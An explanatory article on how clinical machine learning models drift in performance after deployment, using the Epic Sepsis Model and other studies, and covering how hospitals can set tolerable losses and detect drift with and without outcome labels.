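# Preventing and Detecting Performance Drift in Clinical Machine Learning Models

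## What performance drift is and where it comes from

Performance drift is a change over time in how well a deployed model does its task, and it is harmful when it makes care worse. Hospitals use machine learning models to estimate risks, read scans and raise alerts. Developers fit these models to the records of earlier patients, so a model's performance can drift when the hospital changes, even if nobody has changed the model.

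The University of Michigan's hospital ran into the problem in the spring of 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. The model computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Michigan's threshold for an inpatient alert was 6 (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off after nurses reported more than they could handle. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to the pandemic's effect on the mix of patients, which meant that fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before.

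It is less certain how much the model itself got worse. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of inpatients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%. But the researchers did not check whether the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and an accurate model would also have flagged a larger share of them. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* describes the tool as having become ineffective, but these counts do not support that claim. Michigan also appears to have switched the original model back on, since *Multicenter Prospective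 Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was using that model for alerts before it installed the second version.

### Three kinds of change

Statisticians write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts, and they classify changes by the part of the relationship between X and Y that they affect.

Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) cites a breast-screening system that began to recall three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment. The update had altered the images, but the AI model had not changed.

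A change in prevalence is a change in P(Y), the frequency of the outcome. This happens, for example, when an epidemic fills the wards with pneumonia patients. Recorded prevalence can also jump without any change in the patients. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson and colleagues, reports that after the US agency that runs Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and the reported death rate among these patients fell.

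Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. At Michigan, for example, the same fever came to imply a different chance of bacterial sepsis. A new clinical guideline can also cause concept drift by changing which patients count as having a disease.

Authors use these terms differently. Rotalinti and colleagues count a change in prevalence as a form of data drift, while Finlayson and colleagues use "dataset shift" for all of these changes. A single event can also cause more than one kind of change. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that vaccination against COVID-19 made the disease rarer and also changed how likely an infected person was to die.

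### Measuring performance on one table of patients

Whether these changes matter depends on how they affect the model's performance, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into two groups. It gives patients in the first group a 40% risk of a condition and raises an alert for them. It gives everyone else a 2.5% risk. The table below uses invented numbers to show the two groups in the year of installation and two years later, when the condition has become rarer.

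| Predicted risk | Patients, year 0 | With the condition | Observed rate | Patients, year 2 | With the condition | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (alert) | 200 | 80 | 40% | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| 2.5% (no alert) | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 840 | 8 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, stays at 80% (80 of 100 patients at the start and 32 of 40 later). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, halves from 40% to 20%.

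Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC here is 0.83 in both years. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. It is exact in year 0 but poor in year 2, when patients with a predicted risk of 40% have an actual risk of 20%.

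Bayes' rule explains why a model can rank patients as well as before while its risk estimates become wrong. In both years the model puts 80% of the patients with the condition into the alert group, and 13.3% of those without it. An alert therefore multiplies the odds of having the condition by 80/13.3, or 6. In year 0 the odds before any alert are 1 to 9, and an alert raises them to 6 to 9, a risk of 40%. In year 2 the odds start at 1 to 24 and rise to 6 to 24, a risk of 20%. The ranking is unchanged because it depends only on the two percentages, but the risk also depends on the starting odds, which have fallen. If the model still reports 40%, a doctor who gives a drug with serious side effects only above a risk of 30% would treat the alert group even though its risk is now 20%.

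*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes an evaluation of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which discrimination held steady while calibration worsened. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures discrimination, would have missed the decline in calibration.

Data drift can also leave a model's ranking and calibration largely intact, as in a case Rotalinti and colleagues describe. If more high-risk patients arrive, more patients cross the treatment threshold, and the number treated rises even though each risk estimate is still about right. A change in the inputs is therefore a reason to check the model, but it doesn't prove harm.

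The loss in performance is easier to judge as a number of patients than as a drop in AUC. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates this number for a sepsis model fitted to intensive-care records from 2008–2010. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms at a 10% risk threshold than its earlier performance implied.

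### What can change around a fixed model

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version of the Epic model was a regression with static coefficients, so whatever changed in Michigan in 2020 was outside the model. Most causes of drift are more ordinary than the pandemic, and the letter by Finlayson and colleagues and its supplement give an example for each row of this table.

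| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | A city hospital that takes over rural practices starts to admit a different mix of people. |
| Scanners | A hip-fracture model relied on the make of the X-ray machine and the date of the order. Its accuracy dropped significantly once researchers matched patients on such details. |
| Laboratory methods | Older troponin blood tests came back positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive ones are positive in a variety of conditions. |
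| Coding | When US health care moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the international disease codes, one in six diagnostic categories shifted in prevalence by more than 20% at once. |
| Treatment | Predictions of cardiovascular risk became miscalibrated over time, most probably because more people took statins. |
| Software | A model for deaths in intensive care lost accuracy suddenly when the hospital changed its data-management software, which recorded identical measurements differently. |
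| How staff use the output | Some analyses found that radiologists who used computer-aided detection on mammograms performed worse with it, apparently because they relied on it too much. |

This fragility arises partly because models learn a hospital's habits as well as its patients' biology. The same supplement cites an analysis in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when a doctor ordered the test mattered more to a model's predictions than the result did. A doctor who orders a test at three in the morning is usually worried about the patient. If the hospital adds that test to a standard bundle for every admission, the order no longer signals worry, and risk scores can rise for patients nobody was worried about.

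Foundation models, such as large language models, are trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The model itself can also change, because the organisation that supplies it (the provider) may update it even when the organisation that uses it in care (the deployer) has changed nothing. Guan and colleagues note that an update meant to improve one ability can damage another.

### Drift and poor initial fit

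People often mistake a second finding about the Epic model for the first. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

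These poor results show that the model fitted the hospital badly from the start, but they are not evidence of drift. Wong, Otles and colleagues analyzed records from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic, as a single set, without comparing an earlier period with a later one.

The model was less accurate than claimed because of how Epic built it. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the validation and heads the hospital committee that oversees such models, explains that Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The model thus learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when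 Michigan researchers later restricted the model to data from before any treatment or test, it did no better than chance. Singh adds that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it measured success against a different definition of sepsis, which he considers of little use to clinicians.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, with very large differences between sites. The model's second version performs better, but its performance still varies between sites, even though each site tuned it to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

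People confuse poor fit at a new site with drift over time because the same statistical test is used to compare data from two places or two dates. Some authors also use one word for both. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, for example, counts a move to a new site as "setting drift". The difference matters when setting up safeguards because a monitor that looks for change compares a model with its own past at the same hospital. It will not detect a model that performed poorly on its first day and has performed equally poorly since. The remedy for poor fit is to test the model locally before it goes live, for instance by running it silently, with its outputs hidden from clinicians. That test also provides the baseline needed to measure drift later.

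### Preventing drift and detecting it

Preventing drift means removing its cause or adapting the model before the change affects patients, while detecting drift means noticing it after the model has already produced worse outputs for some patients. Finlayson and colleagues recommend doing both when a hospital adopts new record software. To prevent drift, the hospital should check before the switch that every variable the model uses still maps to the right field in the new system. To detect drift, it should watch the model's inputs and outputs for statistical changes after the switch.

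Prevention depends on knowing that a change is coming. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) separates shifts that a hospital can anticipate, such as a well-publicised policy change, from unannounced shifts that only monitoring will reveal. Many of the changes in the table above could in principle be anticipated, because somebody in the hospital signs the order for a new scanner or laboratory test, but that person may not know which models depend on it. Detection is also difficult, because a model's results vary by chance from month to month and a method has to distinguish a real change from that variation.

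Hospitals can detect drift in four ways. Automated monitoring software tracks a model's inputs and outputs, or its accuracy once outcomes are known, and raises an alarm when they leave their normal range. In expert review, clinicians judge a sample of cases themselves and compare their judgments with the model's. Hospitals can also compare the model's results with external benchmarks, either a reference collection of cases or the results of other hospitals. Clinician feedback consists of reports from people who work with the model, such as the nurses in Michigan.

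## How much loss is harmful, and how soon it must be caught

No published figure specifies how much accuracy a clinical model can lose before it becomes unsafe. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, call the definition of clinically acceptable performance an open area of research. Each hospital therefore has to set its own limit, preferably before the model goes live, so that disappointing results don't influence the choice.

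Rotalinti and colleagues, who report the consensus of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, recommend a warning threshold that prompts a closer look and an action threshold that prompts an intervention. They allow these thresholds to be expressed in several ways, including as a drop in AUC or as the number of patients whose treatment would change. The number of patients is easier to weigh against harm.

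### Setting a tolerable loss

Missed cases and false positives rarely do equal harm. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that a screening system can tolerate more false positives, which mainly take up staff time, while a triage or diagnostic system needs tighter limits because even a few more missed cases can endanger patients.

Decision curve analysis puts both errors on one scale, called net benefit. A doctor who gives a drug only above a risk of 30% implicitly judges that treating three sick patients is worth treating seven others unnecessarily. Each unnecessary treatment therefore cancels 3/7 of the gain from a necessary one. In the previous section's invented table of 1,000 patients, the model at first flagged 80 patients with the condition and 120 without it, so the net benefit was 80 − (3/7 × 120), or about 29. Two years later it flagged 32 with the condition and 128 without it, and the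 net benefit fell to about −23. A negative value means patients would be better off if doctors ignored the model and treated nobody.

The result changes if the alert leads only to a cheap blood test that doctors consider worthwhile above a risk of 10%. Each false alarm then cancels 1/9 of the gain from a true one, and the net benefit in the later year is about 18, compared with −67 for testing all 1,000 patients. The same drift that is harmful when the alert triggers a risky drug is therefore tolerable here.

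The limit also depends on what staff would do without the model. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with a dangerous condition, and nurses' routine checks alone would find 65%. If the nurses come to rely on the alerts and check less, a sensitivity below 65% leaves patients worse off than before the hospital installed the model. The action threshold has to be above 65%, since more patients will come to harm while staff investigate. A hospital can measure the nurses' unaided detection rate during the silent run before launch.

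### Statistical and clinical significance

A statistical test cannot replace such a limit, because its result depends on how many cases the hospital has collected. In a large health system with 10,000 labelled positives (patients known to have the condition), a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect a trivial fall in sensitivity, from 80% to 79%, four times out of five. In a small hospital with 100 labelled positives, the same test will miss a serious fall, from 80% to 75%, about two times out of three.

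*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* reports that the model's AUC was significantly lower in live use than in the original study, but the decline was modest and performance remained high. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis models, but decision curve analysis showed no effect on their clinical usefulness. Davis, Walsh and Matheny explain that miscalibration matters most near the risk at which a decision changes. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, an error that raises the prediction from 28% to 32% changes the decision, while an error that raises it from 2% to 4% does not.

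A large change in a metric can also come from a decision about where to use the model. The same paper describes a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In its first year, the model flagged a median of 19 patients for each one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. In February 2021 that number rose to 136 because the hospital had begun using the model on a much broader population, though it was only 22 among the original kind of patients. Whether 136 is acceptable depends on how burdensome each follow-up is.

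An overall figure can stay within its limit while care for one group gets worse. Suppose women make up a tenth of the patients with a condition. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 62% among women and rises from 80% to 82% among men, overall sensitivity stays at 80%.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for such changes in 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They used cases from 2013 to fit models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then compared the models' performance by race and sex every quarter until 2023. The gaps between groups changed over time. Recalibrating a model whenever its overall calibration worsened restored fairness in some cases but widened the gaps in others. At first, the pneumonia model's sensitivity was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men, with a confidence interval from 1 to 34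 points. The interval is wide because women accounted for only 8% of the operations that year. A hospital that sets a limit for each group needs to check that it has enough cases in each group to enforce it.

### How fast performance decays

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years of deployment. But studies that followed individual models found that risk estimates often become inaccurate while the models still rank patients about as well as before, and that some models' performance hardly changes for years.

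The seven kidney-injury models mentioned earlier are the standard example of gradual drift. Davis, Lasko and colleagues fitted them to 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2% by 2012, while the AUC had stayed at roughly 0.75. A model that kept predicting the 2003 average would by 2012 have overstated the risk by about a quarter. All seven models did come to overestimate the risk. The error kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found the same pattern of stable ranking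 and worsening calibration in models predicting death within 30 days of admission.

Gradual drift can become large. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while actual deaths had fallen to 2.8%, so the predicted risk was about 2.7 times the actual rate. The model's AUC showed no systematic decline over this period. One proposed reason for the growing gap is that better anaesthesia and surgery made surgeons more willing to operate on patients the model rated as high-risk.

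Performance changed faster during the COVID-19 period. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. They recalculated it for more than five million patients a year and treated the 10% with the highest scores as high-risk. No measure of performance changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the December 2020 scores, positive predictive value had dropped from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponds to 18,288 more false positives, while sensitivity stayed at about 48%.

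Almost all of the loss came from the outcome becoming rarer. The share of patients who died or were hospitalized fell by about a fifth, from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the score always flags a tenth of patients, positive predictive value fell in nearly the same proportion. Most of the drift appeared in the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes date from the first three months of 2020. Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the pandemic, but the pandemic was only beginning in the United States in those months, so something else may have contributed. The harm also depended on how the score was used. The Veterans Health Administration tracks how many high-risk patients receive palliative care, and this statistic became less reliable as more of the patients flagged as high-risk turned out not to be.

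In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models in routine use at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table shows the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. Each cell lists the slope before launch, in the first six months and after that.

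| What the model predicts | Label delay | Calibration slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 7–30 days | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

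In the intensive-care and sepsis models, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the AUC had changed by only 0.01. Part of this early loss may reflect a poor fit to live data rather than drift, because the baseline data come from before launch. The further decline after the sixth month is better evidence of drift. All four models come from one organisation, so models elsewhere may decline at different rates.

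*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) found the same pattern developing more slowly when it applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to US health surveys up to 2024. The AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.850. For every 100 cases the model predicted, the surveys recorded 101 in 2016 and 79 in 2024.

Other results were more stable. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) tested models that predict death in Hong Kong's intensive care units, using patients from 2018. A model fitted to 2008 data reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.88 for one fitted to 2017 data, but the comparison did not measure calibration. In the surgical study by Davis and colleagues, the mortality model needed recalibration twice in ten years, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Death may therefore be one of the steadier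 outcomes to predict, although EuroSCORE, which also predicted deaths, became very poorly calibrated.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny reported no significant trend in the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions at Vanderbilt for two and a half years from January 2018. The ratio may have declined in the last year of the study, which could mean that the model was getting worse or that the hospital was preventing more readmissions.

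A fixed yearly review is a poor fit because performance decays unevenly. The surgical readmission model needed two recalibrations in 2014, two in 2020, one in each of two other years, and none in the remaining six. In their kidney-injury study, Davis and colleagues also recommend updating models in response to periods of rapid drift, not only on an annual or twice-yearly schedule.

### The delay between a change and the response

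How many patients a loss affects depends on its size and on how long it lasts. The total delay is a sum:

total delay = label delay + time to gather enough cases + time to investigate + time to act

For a monitor that relies on outcomes, the detection delay is the label delay plus the time to gather cases. The expected harm is the number of extra errors per day multiplied by this delay.

The label delay depends mostly on the condition, and ranged from a day to eight weeks in Kopanitsa's four systems. The time to gather cases depends on how common the condition is and how many patients the hospital sees. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. A hospital with eight such cases a day would collect that many in two to four weeks, while one with a single case a day would need three to seven months.

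Investigation can be quick when the fault is technical. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Mayo Clinic team maintained a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The team checked a dashboard every Monday and Thursday, usually for five to ten minutes, and most faults ended the same day. But a fault that began just after Thursday's check could go unnoticed until Monday. Some problems were also harder to recognise. An apparent gradual decline in troponin blood tests came from a new laboratory code that the model was not set up to read. The time to act depends on who has the authority to change the model or switch it off, which a later section covers.

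An invented example shows how these delays add up. A model screens 200 patients a day, and 8 of them (4%) have the condition. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it misses 1.6 of those 8 a day. Labels arrive after 30 days. The hospital tests once whether sensitivity has fallen, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, so the test will detect the fall four times out of five.

The number of labelled positives the test needs is

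n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 60%, n is 29, which takes 4 days to collect at 8 a day. The result is then available 34 days after the fall, and by that time the model has missed 34 × 1.6, or about 54, more patients than it would have before.

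| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Extra missed patients per day | Positives needed | Days to gather them | Days until the result | Extra missed patients by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 29 | 4 | 34 | 54 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 419 | 53 | 83 | 33 |
| 78% | 0.16 | 2,534 | 317 | 347 | 56 |

Smaller falls in performance can do more harm before they are detected, because the number of cases needed to detect a fall grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. Halving the fall halves the number of patients missed per day but roughly quadruples the time needed to gather enough cases, so the total harm by the time of detection roughly doubles. By the same arithmetic, a fall of 2 points does about ten times as much harm before it is found as a fall of 20.

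The best way to shorten the delay therefore depends on the size of the loss. For the fall to 60%, the hospital spends 30 of the 34 days waiting for labels, so faster labels would help most, for example by having experts review recent cases. For the fall to 78%, faster labels would hardly help, and the hospital would need more cases, perhaps by pooling data with other hospitals. During two weeks of investigation and preparation, the hospital would miss another 22 patients after the fall to 60%, but only 2 after the fall to 78%.

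Harm to a small group is hard to detect for the same reason. If women account for a tenth of the positives in this example, the hospital sees an average of 0.8 a day. Detecting a fall from 80% to 62% among women takes 36 positives, or 45 days, compared with 5 days if the fall affected everyone.

These figures assume that sensitivity falls suddenly, that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly, and that it tests the data only once, after collecting the required number of cases. A real monitor tests repeatedly, so it needs methods such as control charts to keep false alarms rare. The figures also assume that every patient with the condition eventually gets a label, including those the model missed. If half of the missed patients are never diagnosed, a real fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% appears in the records as a fall from 89% to 75%.

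A hospital should therefore also state the loss it will tolerate as a number of patients over a period. In this example, a fall of two points means about 58 more missed patients a year.

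## Automated monitoring without patient outcomes

In the previous section's example, the hospital needed 34 days to detect a large fall in sensitivity, and it spent 30 of them waiting for labels. Some monitoring needs no labels. On the day a model runs, software can check that its input fields are complete, compare its inputs and outputs with earlier ones, and compare its outputs with those of other models. These checks can give a warning within hours, but none of them measures accuracy directly.

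### Missing and outdated values

The simplest checks catch broken data feeds. Suppose 5% of patients normally have no result for a certain blood test. Among 200 patients a day, about 10 would have no result, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a software change raises that count to 30, it is more than six standard deviations above normal, and the fault is obvious on the first day. Checks for wrong units and impossible values work just as quickly.

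A field can also hold a value that is too old to be useful. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the University Hospital of Bern that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A clinician could mistake the falling score for improvement when it reflected the lack of a recent test. The developers had looked for this effect before launch and found little of it, but their evaluation left out times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing. A monitor should therefore track how old each value is as well as whether it is present.

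### Comparing new data with old

For a single input, a common measure of change is the population stability index (PSI). The hospital sorts the input's values into bins and compares the share of patients in each bin with the share at launch:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If 50% of patients used to arrive by ambulance and 70% do now, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. By convention, a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 indicates a moderate change, and a PSI above 0.25 indicates a large one.

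Checking inputs one at a time misses changes in how they combine. Fever and a high white-cell count might each be as common as before but occur together less often. A two-sample test can compare all the inputs at once. One widely used version, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), would compare 500 earlier patients with 500 recent ones as follows:

1. The software turns each patient's record or scan into a list of numbers.
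2. It scores the similarity of every pair of patients, from 1 for identical lists to nearly 0 for very different ones.
3. It averages these scores among the earlier patients, among the recent patients, and between the two groups. The test statistic is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. If the averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, the statistic is 0.06. It would be close to zero if the groups were alike.
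4. It pools all 1,000 patients, splits them at random into two groups of 500 and recalculates the statistic, and it does this 1,000 times. If 12 of the random splits give 0.06 or more, the p-value is about 0.012, and a monitor with a 5% limit raises an alarm.

A hospital can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. It labels each record with its period, trains the classifier on some of the records and tests it on the rest. The further the classifier's AUC rises above 0.5, the better it can tell the periods apart. The inputs the classifier relies on most show where to look for the change.

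In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used both the PSI and a classifier at a hospital in Perth, Western Australia. They fitted a model to emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need admission, then applied it to 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The classifier distinguished the two periods with an AUC of 0.70. The admission model still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.860 in the original data. But its calibration worsened, and the average gap between predicted and observed admission rates grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Its forecasts of the beds needed each day were off by an average of 7.4, at a hospital that admitted about 62 patients a day.

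These input measures would have been a poor guide to when the model got worse. The PSI for the patient's main complaint was above the conventional limit of 0.25 in all but one quarter from 2018 on, so a monitor using that limit would have raised an alarm almost continuously, yet most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

### Estimating accuracy from predicted risks

If a model's predicted risks are right, a hospital can use them to estimate the model's accuracy without labels. In the first section's invented table, the predicted risks of 40% and 2.5% imply that 80 patients in the alert group and 20 in the rest have the condition. This gives an estimated sensitivity of 80% and an estimated positive predictive value of 40%. Both estimates were correct in the year the model was installed.

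Two years later the model raised 160 alerts, and its true positive predictive value had halved to 20%. The same calculation now gives an estimated 64 patients with the condition in the alert group and 21 in the rest, for an estimated sensitivity of 75% and positive predictive value of 40%. Because every alert has a predicted risk of 40%, the estimated positive predictive value would stay at 40% however far the true value fell.

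The method assumes that patients with a given predicted risk still have the outcome at that rate. This holds if the only change is that the hospital admits more high-risk patients, but not if calibration has worsened. The studies in the previous section found that calibration is often the first aspect of performance to decline.

A different assumption gives the right answer in this example. Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018, assumes that the condition has become rarer or more common but that patients with it, and patients without it, look the same as before. The model originally flagged 80% of patients with the condition and 13.3% of those without it. If a share π of patients now has the condition and the model flags 16% of everyone, then

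0.80 × π + 0.133 × (1 − π) = 0.16

This gives π = 0.04, the true prevalence, and a positive predictive value of 20%. But the 160 alerts fit either assumption equally well, so the hospital cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the positive predictive value is 40% or 20%. It needs labels for some of the flagged patients, and 33 would be enough by the previous section's formula.

### Shifted inputs and lost performance

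Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, describe inputs that shifted without a measured loss of performance. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Their model predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They ran MMD tests on the images (compressed to 512 numbers each), on the model's outputs, and on both together. To simulate monitoring during the pandemic, they repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods.

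The model's average AUC stayed roughly level through the first wave of COVID-19. The combined test detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. The stable AUC is only partly reassuring because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so it does not show how the model performed on the new disease. Software also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such labels unreliable too.

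The same team then created artificial shifts in samples of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a shift when images from patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the recent sample, but the replacement had to reach 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. The researchers could not explain the difference between the age groups. With samples of 500 images, the test did not detect the extra men even at 50%. The pandemic was a large enough change to detect with 500 images, but a subtler one would require thousands, which a small hospital might take months to collect.

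The performance of clinical models can also remain stable when patients differ from those in the training data. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports a year of stable performance for a model that predicts blood-culture results. Its patients included 328 with COVID-19, although there were none in the training data.

Performance can also fall when the inputs look the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccines existed to predict COVID-19 deaths. Once most patients had been vaccinated, it would dangerously overestimate their risk. If vaccination status is not an input, a vaccinated and an unvaccinated patient can have identical inputs, and no test on those inputs will reveal that the risk has changed.

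Noori and colleagues may have found a real case of performance falling without a change in the inputs. They studied a model at Mount Sinai in New York that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. In severe weather, its AUC fell by up to 0.084 from a baseline of 0.646. The team discovered this by matching the predictions with attendance and weather records. They do not report whether the inputs also changed, but a storm on the day of an appointment doesn't change a patient's history.

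Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore argue that hospitals should treat a shift in the data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses and test each one. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of the data before and after deployment, M₀ and M₁ the model's performance on them, and τ the largest loss the hospital will tolerate. The two null hypotheses are:

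- no data shift: p₀ = p₁
- no unacceptable loss: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

Only the second includes a tolerable loss, and testing it requires labels.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a data shift first and, if there is one, testing performance and looking for the patients it affects. This reduces the need for labels, but it is reliable only if the first test catches every important change. Their test for concept drift compares inputs and labels together, so it needs labels too. A hospital that tests only the inputs and waits for an alarm before collecting labels would miss the vaccination problem. The paper describes the scarcity of labels as an open problem.

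### Detection and retraining in seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested label-free monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The model being monitored used 91 inputs to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers tried several monitoring methods on artificial shifts and chose a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on the outputs of a model trained on the original data.

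The monitor detected differences between age groups, between patients admitted from different places, and between academic and community hospitals. It also detected changes in how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) one hospital ran. These changes affected the model's performance. Its AUC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease and, after the change in BNP testing, by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system.

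When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, the monitor did not detect a shift. It works on a model's outputs, so it should not flag a new test that barely affects the predictions. Detection also depended on the time window. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but a 14-day rolling window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

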